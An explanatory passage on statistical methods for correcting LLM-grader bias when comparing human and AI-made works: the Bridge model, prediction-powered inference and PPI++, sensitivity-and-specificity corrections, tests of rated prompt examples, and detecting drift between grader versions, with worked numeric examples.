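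A correction could apply to a source that nobody has rated if the disagreement came from measurable features, such as length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge that estimates the influence of such features:

Z(LLM) = β × Z(human) + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Z(human) and Z(LLM) are scores on hidden scales with cutpoints, like those in the ordered-probit model. Each X is a feature of the text, and its γ is how much that feature raises or lowers the LLM's score for texts that people like equally.

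The researchers fit the model in three steps:

1. They obtain the probability that the LLM gives each possible rating, either directly from the model or from 50 runs.
2. They find the hidden scores and cutpoints that best reproduce these probabilities.
3. They fit an ordinal regression that predicts the human ratings from the LLM's hidden scores and the features.

Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected score, (Z(LLM) − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …) / β.

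The team tested six LLM graders on rated answers from BiGGen Bench and on votes from Chatbot Arena. The corrected probabilities predicted human judgements better than the raw ones, even without any features and with only 20 to 320 human ratings.

When the team added features, all six graders scored longer answers lower than people's ratings predicted. The coefficients for length ran from −0.39 to −0.83 on BiGGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the graders also gave too little credit for creative and engaging answers and too much for bold text. The length result is surprising because other studies have found that LLM graders favour long answers.

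Random noise in the graders' scores could explain part of it. Suppose people rate artists 1 point above an AI system on average, and a grader's scores are people's scores plus noise. The grader's average gap is then also 1 point. If the noise has the same variance as people's scores within each source, the best prediction of a human score is half the grader's score, plus a constant, plus 0.5 if the work is by an artist. Rearranged into Bridge's form, this gives β = 2 and γ = −1 for artists, so the grader seems to score artists a point too low even though its average gap is correct. Likewise, if people like longer answers, a noisy grader will seem to undervalue length. In both datasets, the small GPT-4.1 nano had the largest length coefficient and GPT-4.1 the smallest, which fits this explanation. Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge in a simulation where the features had a curved effect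 on the LLM's score, but that simulation didn't include this kind of noise.

This problem affects the interpretation of γ more than the corrected scores. To correct a source gap, a researcher could include the source as a feature, but estimating its γ requires human ratings from every source. A correction based only on features such as length could extend to a new source only if those features explain the whole disagreement between the LLM and human raters. The researcher can test this by fitting the model without one of the rated sources and checking whether it predicts the mean human rating for that source.

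### Estimating a source gap from a few human ratings

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine scores with a few human ones. For each source, the researcher takes the grader's mean over many works and adds the average difference between people's and the grader's scores on a smaller random sample:

corrected gap = grader's gap + (mean of people − grader for A) − (mean of people − grader for B)

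Suppose a grader scores 1,000 works from each of two sources, and both people and the grader score another 50 from each:

| | Artists | AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader, 1,000 works | 4.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| People, 50 works | 5.1 | 4.1 | +1.0 |
| Grader, the same 50 works | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| People − grader | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Corrected mean | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |

The correction of +1.0 is the rater-by-source interaction, estimated from the 50 works per source that both humans and the grader rated. The human ratings alone also give a gap of 1.0 between the artists' works and the AI works. However, the grader scored the 50 artists' works slightly above the other artists' works and the 50 AI works slightly below the other AI works, so the sample probably exaggerates the gap. The corrected estimate is 0.8.

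A single correction for both sources would not work, because adding the same constant to both means does not change the gap between them. The average of +0.4 and −0.6 is −0.1, and adding it to both means gives 4.5 and 4.7. The gap is still −0.2, with the wrong source ahead.

The grader makes the estimate more precise, but the gain is modest. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each source and correlate at 0.68, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.20 with human ratings alone to 0.17. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to the grader's scores when they are less informative. With the best weight, about 0.65 here, the standard error is 0.15 and the gap is 0.87. The number of human ratings that would be equally precise on their own is

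n(effective) = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human-rated works per source, N is the total number of works per source and ρ is the correlation within a source. Here the 50 human ratings are worth about 89.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the method only if the squared correlation, ρ², is at least about 0.4, and finds almost no benefit below 0.2. Many graders of creative work fall short of the recommended 0.4. For the Japanese jokes, the highest correlation across all the responses was 0.27, so 50 human ratings used with the method would be about as informative as 54 without it. For the drawings, the highest correlation for unguided GPT-4o was 0.44, which gives a ρ² of 0.19.

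One of Arawjo's examples uses real essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = .47), but the average scores from six LLMs did (p = .0002), even though those averages agreed well with human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). After prediction-powered correction with those 30 human ratings per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = .31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples, the corrected test was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance if the topics did not differ.

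In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores produced false findings most often when the grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the grader's scores have little random noise. The correction is therefore still needed when agreement is good.

The method works only if the researcher picks the human-rated works at random within each source. Arawjo advises rating at least 30 per source and not using the same works to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on those works than it is on the rest. The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty of the correction. It would be far too narrow if the researcher subtracted an estimated bias and then treated all the adjusted scores as human ratings.

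### When a shared correction makes the gap worse

A shared constant leaves the gap unchanged, but a shared stretch can enlarge an error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed this with two AI models' answers to biology questions, where the true answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two LLM graders marked the answers right or wrong:

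| Gap, Gemma 3 − Qwen 2.5 | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections (PPI++) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction uses the formula

accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / J

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader marks right, specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, and J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that marks at random has a J of 0. If both models get the same correction, the corrected gap between them is the uncorrected gap divided by J.

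The graders' J was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected gaps by Qwen's values gives almost exactly the estimates from the shared correction, so that correction magnified a gap that already had the wrong sign. Correcting each source separately gave the right sign but a gap about three times too large. With Mistral Large, the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each source and treating every estimate with caution when J is low.

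### Do rated examples teach judgement or the source ranking?

Another way to correct a grader is to put human-rated examples in its prompt, as in the guided GPT-4o condition of the drawing study. Results elsewhere have been weaker. Modarres and colleagues found that examples generally lowered LLMs' agreement with people about Persian texts. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to 80 rated examples, its predictions improved only slightly.

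Examples can also shift scores without improving judgement. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) added a reference answer labelled with the top score of 5 to the prompt. This changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores, while reordering the rubric or replacing the numbers with letters changed at most 25% on the same two datasets. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), very good or very bad examples shifted grades towards the most recent example, and showing the examples from best to worst led to lower grades. If the examples always present the sources in the same order, this effect could be mistaken for a judgement about the sources, so the order should be random.

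To find out what a grader learns from the examples, a researcher can change them and see which results survive:

| Change to the examples | If the grader copies the source ranking | If it learns to judge works |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one source | It misplaces that source | It places the source about where people do |
| Swap scores between works from the same source | The source order survives | Agreement about individual works falls |
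| Swap scores between sources | The order changes to match the new scores | Agreement falls, but the order needn't follow the new scores |

Leaving out one source is a weak test if another source looks similar. In the drawing study, the same image generator made both kinds of AI drawing. A grader that had seen only the self-guided drawings could give the human-inspired ones low scores because of the shared style. A stricter test would leave out both kinds and check whether the grader still places AI drawings below those by artists and non-artists. The researcher should also compare correlations within each source before and after adding examples, since a fixed bonus or penalty for each source can't raise those correlations.

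Third, swapping scores may have little effect because the grader ignores them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replacing the correct labels in examples with random ones barely reduced language models' accuracy on classification tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Wrong labels did more harm in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), where accuracy at sorting banking questions fell by 11.4 percentage points when 40% of the labels on 20 examples were wrong. A researcher therefore can't assume in advance whether a grader uses the scores.

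As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used either check on an LLM grader that compares content sources. The nearest design is in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which put a scored example from the same task category in the prompt and used an example from a different category as a control. Similarly, *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) tested whether a correction based on 25 examples had only taught a model how often each answer occurs. The corrected answers were about 30 percentage points more accurate than random rearrangements with the same number of each answer, so the correction had done more than match the frequencies. The equivalent test for a grader is to shuffle its scores within each source, which keeps the gap between sources but removes any agreement about individual works.

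### When the model changes

A correction applies only to the model version it was estimated for. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a team scored artists' works before such an update and an AI system's works after it, the change in severity would look like a difference between the sources. Scoring all the sources with the same version avoids this.

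Researchers can detect such changes by having both versions score the same anchor works. With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes between versions. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays. When researchers compare sources, the anchor set has to include works from each one, because a change in severity that is equal for all sources doesn't affect the comparison. Detecting a difference between two sources' changes takes about twice as many works from each source as detecting a change of the same size in one source alone.

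A new version of the grader doesn't require new human ratings. As Fiedler notes, the researcher can run it on the works people have already rated and recalculate the correction.
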